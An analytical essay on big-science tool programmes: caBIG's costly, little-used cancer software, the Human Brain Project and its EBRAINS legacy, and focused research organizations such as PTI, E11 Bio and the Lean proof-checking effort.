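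The clinical trial software was the largest investment and the most disappointing. It cost at least $50 million according to the review, and about $100 million according to the National Cancer Institute's *Board of Scientific Advisors Minutes of Meeting* (2011) for March 1. In the chart, eight of the 51 centres had any of it in routine use, though another table from the programme listed 15 centres as users of its data collection tools. By comparison, 60% to 70% of cancer centres had bought one of two commercial systems, OnCore or Velos.

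Only one centre, at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, used the whole clinical suite. In 2006, individual investigators there were still keeping patient information in spreadsheets on their laptops. The university had no old system to replace and no money for a new one, so free software was very attractive. But Cheryl Lane, who ran its research computing, told Goldberg that the tools were "not really ready" when NCI released them. Each tool took up to a year of work, and the finished system needed a staff of 15. A centre that already had a working system would have had much less reason to do this work.

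### caArray, GenePattern and caTissue

caArray stored data from microarrays, glass slides or chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. It cost $9.3 million to develop, more than any of the other 31 research tools in its group. Researchers could already use GEO or ArrayExpress, both free public databases, or buy a commercial program such as GeneSpring. Several smaller cancer centres adopted caArray, but most of the genome research groups that the reviewers interviewed did not, because they found it cumbersome and hard to adapt. Some staff whom NCI was paying to promote caBIG had installed it, demonstrated it and still failed to interest anyone.

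caBIG's own support centre for the tool counted about a dozen serious users, which comes to more than $750,000 for each. caArray was also about to become outdated, because researchers were switching from microarrays to RNA sequencing. The reviewers thought that a small fraction of the money would have been enough to add the missing features to databases that people already used.

GenePattern received the most praise of the 32 tools. It lets researchers run analyses of genetic data and link them in sequence. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had built it and attracted users before caBIG became involved. NCI spent $1.8 million to make it compatible with caBIG, and the programme's support centres helped people install and learn it, a kind of help that academic software often lacks.

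The reviewers concluded that successful tools mostly came from projects that academic institutions had already developed fairly well. This is a good lesson, but the costs of the two tools are not directly comparable. The $9.3 million paid for building caArray from scratch, whereas the $1.8 million excludes whatever the Broad Institute and its other funders had already spent on GenePattern. caBIG could also choose GenePattern after seeing that it worked. If every funder waited until a tool was known to work, somebody else would have to pay for the first versions, including those that failed.

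caTissue shows that a programme can sometimes start a successful tool itself. It keeps track of the blood and tissue samples in a centre's freezers, recording what each sample is and where it went. Teams at the University of Pittsburgh and Washington University in St Louis developed it for about $5 million. There was little commercial software for this job, and several centres had no established system to replace. They could also try something new without much risk, since they did not consider the job critical. caTissue became by far the most widely adopted of caBIG's tools for laboratory research, and some centres used it to merge several small collections of samples.

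Even caTissue's popularity is only partly evidence that NCI had found an unmet need. NCI pressed its centres to use caBIG tools and gave them extra money to do so. Many centres had to modify caTissue heavily, and some tried it and then wrote their own system. By 2011, Goldberg's sources said that commercial products were moving into the same market.

### Seven reasons for failure

The National Cancer Institute's reviewers blamed seven problems, starting with a "cart-before-the-horse" vision. caBIG's managers had developed powerful technology and expected important uses to follow. The reviewers would have started with a study that could change cancer research, then built whatever it needed. They struggled to find any project that had used caBIG and couldn't have been done with cheaper or existing software.

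The managers had also failed to settle what "data sharing" meant or which data researchers needed to share. Most adopters used the tools to share data within their own laboratory or a small group. Hospitals had rules to protect patients, and one interviewee said their centre did not really want to share data anyway. Genome centres and Hubble's observers, by comparison, worked under rules that made their data public. caGRID could move data between centres that wanted to exchange them, but it gave other centres no incentive to share.

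The second problem was a "build it and they will come" mentality, the belief that free software would spread because it was free. The licence is only a small part of the cost of a clinical system. A hospital also has to train nurses and data managers, install updates, and connect the system to its laboratory results, consent forms and medical records. Arkansas paid nothing for its software but still needed 15 people. ImageNet was far easier to adopt, because a graduate student could download it and try a program on it without changing how anyone else worked.

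Third, the reviewers thought caBIG had tried to do too much. They pointed out that the centres had asked mainly for help with clinical data in 2003, and that the programme then tackled almost every area of cancer research. But a lack of focus cannot be the whole explanation, because caBIG spent more on clinical software than on anything else. Its clinical tools took so long to develop that companies met much of the need first. A funder who asks researchers what they lack should therefore also ask who else is likely to supply it, and how soon.

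The fourth and sixth problems concerned organisation. caBIG managed scientific research through the same rigid subcontracts it used for software, with very short proposal deadlines, monthly reports and frequent funding gaps. It also put clinical computing and basic biology under one management, although few experts in one could judge work in the other. Many researchers thought the contractors understood technology but not cancer research, and had steered money towards problems that the contractors found interesting.

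A long dispute over software for recording trial data illustrates the opaque decisions and the poor fit with users. NCI chose Medidata's system over one from Velos, although few cancer centres used Medidata's, which was used by drug companies. According to the review, NCI did so because Medidata was willing to provide open-source code. Velos protested, and the US Government Accountability Office twice ruled in its favour. Roy Jones of MD Anderson Cancer Center told Goldberg that Medidata's system made sense for the national groups that start 15 or 20 large trials a year. His hospital started about 1,000 a year, most of them small, and needed software to manage each trial from the first proposal to the final report.

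Fifth, NCI could not afford to maintain, update and support so many products indefinitely. The self-sustaining community had not appeared, so caBIG licensed companies that centres could hire to install its free tools. But a centre that had to pay a company anyway might as well buy a more mature commercial product.

While examining this business model, the reviewers also found a likely reason why researchers had apparently kept quiet for years about faults that many of them knew about. NCI was paying for staff at most centres to promote and install caBIG tools, and some of these staff also worked on the centre's general computing. The centres were best placed to judge the software, but one that complained that the tools did not work might have lost a useful employee. caBIG held many user meetings, but interviewees said that these were mostly about marketing and that feedback changed little.

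Finally, caBIG lacked independent oversight, which the reviewers thought could have prevented most of the other problems. It had no outside scientific advisory board, and a committee of its own senior staff made the final decisions. The managers could use subcontracts to start projects without NCI's normal scientific review, which they defended as a way to be "nimble".

They had a point, since ordinary peer review can be bad at judging tools. Reviewers turned down Fei-Fei Li's federal grant applications for ImageNet, and NIH reviewers around 1990 regarded technology development as a side activity. NHGRI responded by setting up a separate panel for genome proposals. It also made grantees present their progress to one another every year, which would have made it harder to hide a tool that nobody used.

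### The standards that survived

The reviewers found complete agreement that caBIG's original goals were worthwhile, and the common vocabularies were its greatest success. By 2011 most of the electronic systems for managing trials at cancer centres included these vocabularies, even commercial systems such as Velos. Companies, hospitals and researchers had worked together on standard forms for recording what happens to patients in trials. Makers of medical imaging workstations were adopting a caBIG standard for radiologists' notes on scans.

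The standards probably spread more easily than the software because a centre could use them without abandoning the system it already had. They also needed a neutral organiser. Before caBIG, small groups had each fought to make their own standard dominant. NCI could bring them together and pay for the meetings, while companies had little reason to do that for their competitors. Shared standards are therefore a clearer example of a public good than another microarray database.

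Some interviewees also faulted the work on standards, saying that technologists ran it without enough input from researchers, took far too long to release each standard and overlooked good ones already in use. Adopting a vocabulary removes one obstacle to sharing data but doesn't guarantee that anyone will share it. The reviewers could not show how much cancer research had gained from the standards.

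### The Genomic Data Commons

The board accepted the review unanimously in March 2011. In its *caBIG® Program Update* (2011), presented that June, the National Cancer Institute agreed to concentrate on standards and on software from the research community, and to hand existing tools to outside open-source groups. It cut caBIG's regular budget for the year from $45 million to $33 million and its stimulus money from $103 million to $43 million.

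A new oversight committee began scoring projects the way NIH panels score grants. The National Cancer Institute's *Board of Scientific Advisors Minutes of Meeting* (2011) for November 7 list the committee's ten criteria. A project had to meet a defined scientific or clinical need, set its measures of success in advance and have a plan for long-term maintenance. The committee also wanted products that people would adopt without being paid to. caArray would have failed that test early, but the test might be too strict for a common standard, which is of little use to the first centre that adopts it.

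The committee's chair, Daniel Masys, was more positive than the reviewers. "caBIG really works," he told The ASCO Post, especially in developing standards. But in April 2012, according to LIMSWiki, NCI began replacing caBIG with the National Cancer Informatics Program. OpenWetWare's *BioMicroCenter:BIG meeting:KlemmTalk*, a set of notes from a talk about the change, lists faster progress on making systems work together among the new programme's goals. NCI was therefore still pursuing caBIG's aim, but no longer trying to supply all the software itself.

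In 2016 NCI opened the Genomic Data Commons, which the University of Chicago runs. The Commons collects data in one place, whereas caGRID left them at each centre. Its staff reprocess the raw sequences with the same software and reference genome, so differences between tumours are less likely to reflect how each laboratory handled the data. The Commons also resembles GenePattern more than caArray in that it began with data researchers already wanted, chiefly from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Researchers had previously downloaded the Atlas data from a repository at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

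The Commons also had an easier task. DNA sequences come in a few standard formats, whereas hospitals record treatments and symptoms in many different ways. By then, NIH policy required the researchers it funds to share large sets of genomic data, much as caBIG's reviewers had recommended. The Commons also does not try to run clinical trials or connect every hospital's records. Its design avoids several of caBIG's mistakes, but we can't tell from it whether better management would have achieved caBIG's much larger original goal.

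## The Human Brain Project and its disputed legacy

Like caBIG, the Human Brain Project put the technology first, but its goal was much more ambitious. Its founders wanted to simulate a human brain in a computer. The project, which the European Union backed from 2013 to 2023, cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed brain atlas and EBRAINS, a collection of online data, software and computing services, but no simulated brain. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether this was a good return on the money.

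### How the Commission chose the project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005. He wanted to simulate a column of rat cortex, a block of about 100,000 neurons that researchers considered a working unit of the brain. By 2009 he was publicising a plan to build a whole brain in a supercomputer. According to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 *Nature* feature reprinted in *Scientific American*, he said the Human Brain Project would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade.

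His chance came in July 2010, when the European Commission invited proposals for "flagships", ten-year technology projects worth about €1 billion each. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) lists scientific vision, benefit to society, and the size of the scientific community involved among the selection criteria. The community criterion gave Markram's team a reason to recruit widely, and more than 240 laboratories were initially due to take part. Many neuroscientists had doubts but joined anyway, because Europe seemed unlikely to offer brain research so much money again. Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, who both run neuroscience laboratories, say they were among them.

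In January 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* calls the selection process a "political black box". Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project, doubts that it would have won without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the project needed that goal to win, even though the goal later turned many scientists against it.

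The original grant proposal, quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), set a more modest goal. It aimed to build a shared computing infrastructure and only "ultimately" to emulate what the brain can do. The project's leaders could therefore say later that infrastructure had always been the main goal, though critics could reply just as fairly that the public had heard about a simulated brain.

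The €1 billion was also partly hypothetical. The Commission planned to pay about half of it, mostly to a core group of laboratories. Other scientists were supposed to raise the rest from national and regional funders for "partnering projects", which needed the core group's approval. The project therefore depended on the goodwill of neuroscientists outside it.

### What a simulation could test

The main scientific objection was that nobody knew which details of the brain a simulation had to include. A modeller can represent a neuron as a single number that rises and falls, or reproduce its branches, the channels in its membrane and the chemistry of its synapses (the junctions where it signals to other neurons). Some of these details presumably matter for memory or perception and others don't, but in 2013 neuroscientists had no theory good enough to tell which.

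No one had measured most of the details, either. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that there was no detailed map of the connections between neurons, and no common format for combining data that laboratories had collected under different conditions. A map the project's scientists later made of one small part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, contains about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Even with only one number for the strength of each synapse, a simulation of that part would need nearly 700 times as many numbers as AlexNet had. AlexNet's makers had ImageNet to help them set theirs, but brain modellers would have had to fill many of the gaps with averages and guesses.

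With so many adjustable parameters, a simulation could produce realistic activity for the wrong reasons. If the activity looked wrong, modellers could not easily tell whether a parameter was wrong or a detail was missing. Either way, they would learn little about the brain. Frégnac and Laurent therefore argued that large simulations make sense only if data constrain them and researchers use them to test a precise hypothesis, and they said the project had not formulated any.

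The project answered this objection by proposing to begin with the mouse, compare each model with biological experiments, and use the mismatches to find out which data were missing. This is close to the epistemic iteration that gave scientists reliable thermometers, and the objection would be too strong if it ruled out every imperfect first model. But iteration works only when researchers keep comparing the model with something outside it. Frégnac and Laurent feared that a massive database would feed simulations without any such check.

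Supporters also recalled that many biologists had once opposed the Human Genome Project. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and faced mostly technological obstacles. Markram's colleague Richard Frackowiak compared the Human Brain Project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Frégnac and Laurent rejected that comparison too, because physicists at CERN share large instruments that collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses.

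### The revolt of 2014

In April 2014, six months after the project started, its leaders announced plans to cut back the experiments that might have provided a check. Markram and the other two members of the executive committee wanted less experimental neuroscience in the second phase and no research on non-human primates. They also removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as perception and memory, from the core project. All 18 principal investigators in the cognitive neuroscience group, including its director, resigned. Markram later said there had been a dispute over how to divide the money.

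On July 7, 154 European neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) called the project's approach too narrow, criticised its management, and asked the Commission to examine both in its coming review. If the review could not fix these problems, the signatories wanted the money to go to individual researchers instead, perhaps through the European Research Council's well-tested grant system. They also pledged that if the Commission rejected their recommendations, they would not apply for partnering projects, which were supposed to bring in half the budget. More than 500 scientists had signed within three days, and about 750 by September.

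The project's members said they were saddened by the letter and invited the signatories to a discussion, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The Commission defended the project's right to decide its scientific scope but agreed to look at its management, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

The project's management was easier to criticize. Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given so much control over a huge public project to one institution and three scientists, two of whom worked there. The graphene flagship, which had the same funder and a similar budget, put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board and had caused little controversy.

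That autumn the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. All but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to the 2015 Scientific American article, which the blog AMICOR reposted. Their report came out on March 19, 2015. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), they objected to the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, Markram above all, and wanted the project to divide its proposed simulation into smaller pieces. They also told the project to set goals it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open part of its budget to outsiders and describe its aims honestly.

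The board had already voted on February 26 to disband Markram's committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), and a governing board of 22 members took over its decisions. The Commission's review also recommended management changes, though slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) later prepared for its funders describe the review as positive. In May the project invited proposals for a new cognitive neuroscience group and set aside €8.9 million for it, about a tenth of the core budget for 2016 to 2018.

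According to Research Professional News, the mediators also warned that they expected less EU funding just as the project's goals were widening, and they found national agencies reluctant to become partners. A reform that added goals could therefore leave less money for each one.

### From simulation to EBRAINS

In March 2016 the project released six online platforms, including ones for brain simulation, high-performance computing, medical data and neurorobotics, which connects simulated brains to real or virtual robots. Scientists outside the project could then use its tools even if they did not share Markram's vision. But Katrin Amunts, who became the project's scientific director that year, admits that the platforms were "rather independent" of one another at first. The project's management also changed several times between 2016 and 2020.

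The medical platform had some of the same difficulties as caBIG's data network. It let hospitals keep patients' records on their own computers and sent the analysis software there, which avoided moving sensitive data across borders. But the system was hard to build under European privacy law. Pipa and colleagues say that its use "has remained limited" and that a later platform for one kind of recording from epilepsy patients was easier to run because it was smaller and more centralized.

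EBRAINS, launched in 2019, was an attempt to combine the platforms into a single infrastructure. By the end of the project it offered about 160 tools that could work together, a searchable catalogue of data and models, and access to supercomputers. In 2021 it joined the official European list of planned research infrastructures, which made long-term support more likely but did not guarantee any money.

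### What the project achieved

Some of the most useful results came from mapping the brain. Project scientists cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells, scanned the sections and reassembled the scans by computer. Because people's brains differ, they repeated this for several brains, and each map shows how likely a given point is to belong to a certain area. The atlas now has more than 200 such maps. Other researchers can attach findings about genes, connections or brain activity to the same coordinates. Project scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex.

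The most promising medical result concerns people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they first have to find it. Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University builds a model of each patient's brain from scans that show its regions and the fibres between them. Each region is given equations that can produce a seizure. Software then adjusts the equations' settings until the model reproduces seizures that doctors recorded with electrodes inside the patient's brain. The final settings suggest where the seizures begin. The French trial EPINOV, which started in 2019 and recruited 356 people, is testing whether this makes surgery more successful.

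This model is much simpler than the simulation Markram promised, because it describes the average activity of large populations of neurons and leaves out individual cells. Pipa and colleagues call such personalised models an "unforeseen" advance. The models' success would partly support the critics, who thought choosing the right details mattered more than including as many as possible. The trial also has the kind of outside check the critics asked for, since doctors can see whether a patient's seizures stop after surgery.

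The project also turned two experimental computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services that outside researchers can use. Their chips imitate networks of neurons, and BrainScaleS runs about 10,000 times faster than a living brain. An ordinary supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, so this speed helps researchers study learning, which can take hours or days.

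The Commission believes these results justify the project. Its panel of five experts, led by Gordon Pipa, credits the project with over 3,000 publications, 12 start-up companies and a "new paradigm of digital neuroscience". The panel argues that smaller projects could not have brought together so many fields. This is plausible for the atlas and EBRAINS, because few laboratories could justify spending an ordinary grant on standards and software for everybody else. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative and has no obvious reason to overstate a rival project's value, also considers EBRAINS valuable and says similar platforms lack its scale.

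### What the same money might have bought

Critics point out that the project did not simulate a human brain, and they doubt that its results are very significant. Frégnac, who stayed in the project, said in the 2023 feature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who also signed, says the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

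The panel made several similar criticisms, which carry more weight because its overall verdict was so favourable. It found that the early work on cognition rarely went beyond the state of the art, that the research on brain-inspired AI was fragmented, and that few products of that research had reached EBRAINS. Even at the end, the panel could not see how the robotics work related to EBRAINS. It also said that the project's models still could not represent functions such as cognition.

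€607 million would have paid for about 300 ordinary research grants of €2 million each, the kind the open letter's signatories wanted the money to fund. 300 independent groups would certainly have published a great deal. They might have made the breakthrough that Wolf missed, but they probably would not have built a common atlas or a shared data catalogue.

If the Commission had turned Markram down in 2013, however, the money might not have gone to ordinary neuroscience grants. It came from a programme for future technologies, and one of the four runners-up in the flagship contest might have received it instead. The comparison with ordinary grants is fairer from 2014 onwards, when the signatories asked the Commission to redirect money it had already promised to brain research.

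Some of the achievements would have existed without the project. SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS both began under earlier grants. BigBrain, the atlas's most detailed model of a single brain, appeared in 2013, the year the project started. The project improved these tools and opened them to more people, but it did not invent them. They resemble caBIG's GenePattern in this respect.

### What the panel's figures can show

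The panel describes the full €607 million as EU money. The 2023 feature reports that only €406 million of this total came from the EU, which is closer to the €430 million that the Commission was planning in 2014 to give the core project. By the feature's figure, the EU paid a third less, which affects any estimate of what European taxpayers got for their money.

The project produced 3,000 publications, including 2,250 journal articles and 124 theses, at an average cost of about €200,000. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to similar scientists on ordinary grants. Many of the project's members already ran well-funded laboratories and would have published anyway. The number of publications also does not measure their importance.

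The 1,029 datasets on EBRAINS are better evidence of a lasting resource. The number shows that scientists deposited data, which they often fail to do, but not that anyone else used the data. The panel says it is unclear how much even other parts of the project used the early data on cognition. A more informative measure, available for the Hubble archive, is the number of papers by people who did not make the observations.

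The number of users is uncertain. The panel reports 8,475 "returning users" from 1,491 institutions in its summary, but calls the same people simply "users" in a later chapter. It also cautions that the project's figures do not separate out people who logged in only once, and that nobody knows exactly how many users came from outside the project. The panel adds that even a much lower number would be impressive for such a new platform, which seems fair. But neuroscience is a large field, and about 1,500 people a month were using the human brain atlas in 2024.

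The project exceeded nine of the 15 performance targets it had set for itself. Most of those nine concerned how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. They are reasonable tests of whether a new service is spreading, but they can't show whether it helped anyone discover something they would otherwise have missed, or how a different project would have done.

Although it was described as independent, the panel also had close ties to the project. All five members had taken part in earlier reviews of it, so they were partly judging the results of their own advice. Commission officials assisted them, and all the interviewees they name worked within the project. The panel therefore knew in detail what the project had produced, but it would have needed to hear from the project's opponents to judge whether the money could have done more elsewhere.

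### Measuring tools in the United States

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, three months after the Commission chose Markram's project. Its planners emphasised new tools for recording and mapping the brain rather than building the programme around one central model. They asked for $4.5 billion over 12 years, according to Bio-IT World. They also let groups compete for the money more openly than the European project had at first.

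This order of work was better suited to a field with little agreed theory. Researchers can test a new microscope on tissue they already understand, and its images remain useful even if the theory that inspired them turns out to be wrong. A large simulation depends much more on having the right theory from the start. More measurements would also have left modellers fewer gaps to fill by guesswork. E11 Bio, a focused research organization, is developing tools for mapping connections between neurons.

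It is unclear whether the American programme achieved more for its money, because it had a larger budget and its discoveries are as hard to credit to particular grants as the European project's. New instruments also produce data that somebody has to store, describe and combine, and EBRAINS was built to help with that work. Ngai defends the European emphasis on gathering data, saying that big science is "not always about moonshots", especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

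### EBRAINS after the project

In March 2023, six months before the Human Brain Project ended, the Commission rejected EBRAINS's application for €38 million to keep running. It reopened the competition that June, and EBRAINS won the money. The grant started in January 2024 and supports 59 institutions in 16 countries, according to EBRAINS. It provides nearly €13 million a year and ends in 2026.

The Commission has since offered a further €32 million for EBRAINS services, with a deadline of June 16, 2026, according to reflecta's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*. Besides running the existing services, applicants are asked to add AI tools, develop new AI models for neuroscience, build a platform for brain-inspired AI and train users, according to CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*. caBIG's reviewers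 doubted that NCI could afford to maintain the program's 70 or so tools, and EBRAINS has more than twice as many.

It is hard to tell how many people would miss EBRAINS if it closed. The head of the responsible Commission department put the number of users above 10,000 in 2024, but this count has the same weaknesses as the earlier one and predates most of the work under the current grant. Other organisations seem to value its experience with data. EBRAINS leads work on common data standards for the European Partnership for Brain Health, and in April 2026 it was invited to join the European Open Science Cloud, a network for sharing research data across many fields.

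EBRAINS depends on fees from its national members and a series of temporary EU grants. A separate project, which began in June 2026 with €1.4 million from the EU, aims to plan EBRAINS's finances and turn it into a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body through which several countries can run a shared service. The countries involved would make binding commitments to support it. CORDIS lists 2029 as the start of regular operation, so EBRAINS will need other money for at least two years after its present grant ends.

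## Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a single full-time team with a few years and a few tens of millions of dollars to build a tool or dataset, a much smaller effort than the Human Brain Project. Its founders are supposed to plan from the start who will maintain the result.

The idea also came from brain research. Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne worked in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. According to MIT (2025), their attempts to start large brain-mapping projects convinced them that nobody supported medium-sized engineering teams. Rodriques ended his 2019 doctoral thesis with a proposal for a nonprofit that would work like a company. Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same gap.

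### Too big for a laboratory, too public for a start-up

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), Rodriques and Marblestone blamed the gap on incentives, since universities reward individual credit over teamwork and companies can't easily profit from public goods. They asked the next US administration to set up 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion. Each would get $25 million to $75 million, roughly ten times a typical academic grant.

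Most microbiology laboratories, for example, work with a few familiar species, such as *E. coli*. Someone who wants to use a more suitable but unfamiliar microbe must first learn how to grow it and get new DNA into it. As Marblestone explains in *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, this work delays the paper an academic needs to win the next grant, and a company with a product to launch will choose the familiar organism. Cultivarium, one of the first two FROs, develops tools for working with unfamiliar microbes, including software that predicts growth conditions from a microbe's genome.

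In 2021 Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil founded the nonprofit Convergent Research to launch focused research organizations (FROs). Its *About us* page reports almost a dozen FROs and almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. That averages roughly $35 million per FRO, including whatever Convergent spends on itself. Convergent says Marblestone is due to step down as chief executive on December 1, 2026.

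According to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), a focused research organization (FRO) usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff and runs for three to seven years on $20 million to $50 million. Each FRO works towards measurable milestones. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a *Nature* article by Marblestone, Gamick, and four others, suggests goals such as improving a measurement's resolution tenfold or collecting a set amount of data.

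The founders also have to plan an exit. They may hand the tool to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company, depending on which is likely to get it to the most users. The 2020 memo ruled out renewal except in unusual cases, to stop FROs from ageing and drifting from their purpose. An end date should prevent anything like caBIG's collection of 70 tools, but if researchers come to rely on a tool, somebody still has to pay to maintain it after the FRO closes.

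### How Convergent chooses projects

Marblestone and Gamick compare technology to a tree, in which one basic capability supports many branches of later inventions, and they look for missing capabilities near the trunk. Scientists rarely have time to plan a $30 million project that nobody has offered to fund, so Convergent runs workshops, hires fellows to survey fields, and asks researchers which tool or dataset would unblock their work. It then drops any project that a university, company or government laboratory could do.

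In April 2025 Convergent Research published some of the results online in its *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, which links each gap in research to capabilities that might fill it, and each capability to related resources. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps suitable for an FRO. Filling them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion at the usual FRO budgets. The estimate may be high because it comes from early surveys by an organization that exists to fill such gaps.

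Focused research organizations depend on scientists knowing what they lack. In ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), Gamick says science is often held back "not by a lack of ideas, but by a lack of institutions". This is nearly the opposite of the argument for funding tools in fields that are short of ideas. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone tells applicants to say exactly what they will build rather than just propose to investigate a question.

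FROs are also a poor fit for Harwit's kind of discovery. The 2020 memo recommends that they hand unplanned findings outside their mission to other researchers to follow up. A team funded to detect X-rays from the Moon would, on that advice, have left Scorpius X-1 to someone else.

### Measuring proteins and mapping neurons

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) is trying to make measuring proteins as cheap as sequencing DNA. Biologists cannot copy protein molecules the way they copy DNA, so they have to detect the molecules already in the sample. They usually cut the proteins into short chains called peptides and send these through a thin column, which releases different peptides at different times. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides as they come out. In the simplest version of this method, each run handles one sample.

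PTI combines two ways of putting many samples through a single run, which biologists call multiplexing. It labels each sample's peptides with one of nine chemical tags that behave alike but differ slightly in weight, so the same peptide from nine samples shows up at nine weights. PTI also starts three groups of samples at staggered times, so the peptide arrives a little later from one group than from another. Software uses the weight and arrival time to work out which sample each signal came from. With nine tags and three starting times, PTI can fit 27 samples in a run.

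Marblestone and Gamick describe the gain as a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples that laboratories can run in parallel. In the FAS interview, however, Marblestone says that FROs have improved the "cost-performance" of protein analysis 27-fold, which is a stronger claim. Running 27 samples at once divides the cost of machine time by 27, but somebody still has to prepare and tag every sample. If machine time makes up a share *m* of the original cost and the other costs stay the same, the total falls by a factor of

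1 / (1 − *m* + *m*/27)

This comes to about 7.5 if machine time was 90% of the cost, and about 21 if it was 99%. Marblestone does not explain how he calculated his figure, which may account for changes in quality as well as price. Even if costs did fall 27-fold, they would still be almost four times as high as the goal of "100x cheaper proteomics" that Rodriques mentions in the same interview.

The 27-fold gain is the founders' own claim. Another laboratory could test the method by mixing human, yeast and bacterial proteins in known proportions and checking whether the method recovers those proportions. The test would need to measure accuracy as well as speed, because weak signals may get lost when 27 samples share an instrument. PTI already works with academics and contract research companies, who could presumably run the test.

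E11 Bio, the FRO that Payne leads, aims to make maps of the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Researchers follow a neuron through a block of tissue by tracing its thin fibres across many images, and a single mistake can join two different cells. E11's method, PRISM, marks neurons with varying combinations of proteins, like barcodes, so software can recognise the same cell further along. E11 has mapped part of a mouse hippocampus this way, but that does not yet demonstrate the hundredfold saving.

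### Lean and machine-checked proofs

Mathematics can benefit from shared infrastructure because experts can spend months checking a long proof and still miss an error. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user defines an even number as twice some whole number and writes the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. The user then gives *m* + *n* as the number whose double is the sum, and Lean checks that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) follows from the rules of arithmetic. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

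Lean is very useful to AI developers because AI models can write convincing proofs that contain mistakes. If a model writes its proofs in Lean, developers can automatically check which ones are correct and train the model on those. In 2024, Google DeepMind used Lean to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medallist, which MIT says was a first for AI.

Lean therefore gives AI mathematics a fast feedback loop and ground truth. But it checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. DeepMind's staff translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation could have led to a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The same problem would be much worse in alignment research, where nobody knows how to write "this system does what its users intend" as a formal statement.

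The FRO deserves only part of the credit for Lean. MIT's article overstates its role by saying that the FRO released the language. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, ten years before the FRO started. Volunteers built a large library of checked mathematics, and in 2022 they finished verifying a difficult theorem for the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who had not been completely sure of his proof. OpenAI also trained a model to prove Olympiad problems in Lean before the FRO existed.

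The FRO added a full-time team to maintain Lean and make it faster and easier to use. Mathematicians and universities have little incentive to do this work, so it fits the gap that Rodriques and Marblestone described. Like caBIG's support for GenePattern, the investment was also fairly safe, because Lean already had enthusiastic users. Marblestone tells FAS that software from FROs helped create an AI mathematics industry with companies worth more than a billion dollars. The companies clearly benefit from Lean, but it is much harder to say how much worse off they would be without the FRO.

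Lean will also be a good test of whether an FRO can arrange for its work to continue after it ends. The team began a five-year mission in 2023, but users will need somebody to maintain the language for much longer. Companies like Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics and already funds Convergent, may be able to pay for Lean's upkeep, though each will be tempted to let the others pay.

### Milestones, management and users

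Convergent originally modeled its milestones on those of DARPA, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that they often couldn't predict the right goals years in advance. They also couldn't use a start-up's measures of progress, such as revenue or its next round of investment. They now advise each FRO to keep one clear long-term aim and revise its near-term goals several times a year. They also recommend go/no-go points, where a team tests the project's premise and may decide to stop.

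Rewriting goals several times a year is sensible for uncertain research, but it makes an FRO harder to judge, because the team can nearly always claim to be on course. Convergent tries to prevent this by sitting on each board and holding teams to the most important milestones. But it also helped choose the projects and raise the money, so it has an interest in their success. An outside funder could keep more control by fixing the go/no-go tests in advance and leaving the team to manage everything else.

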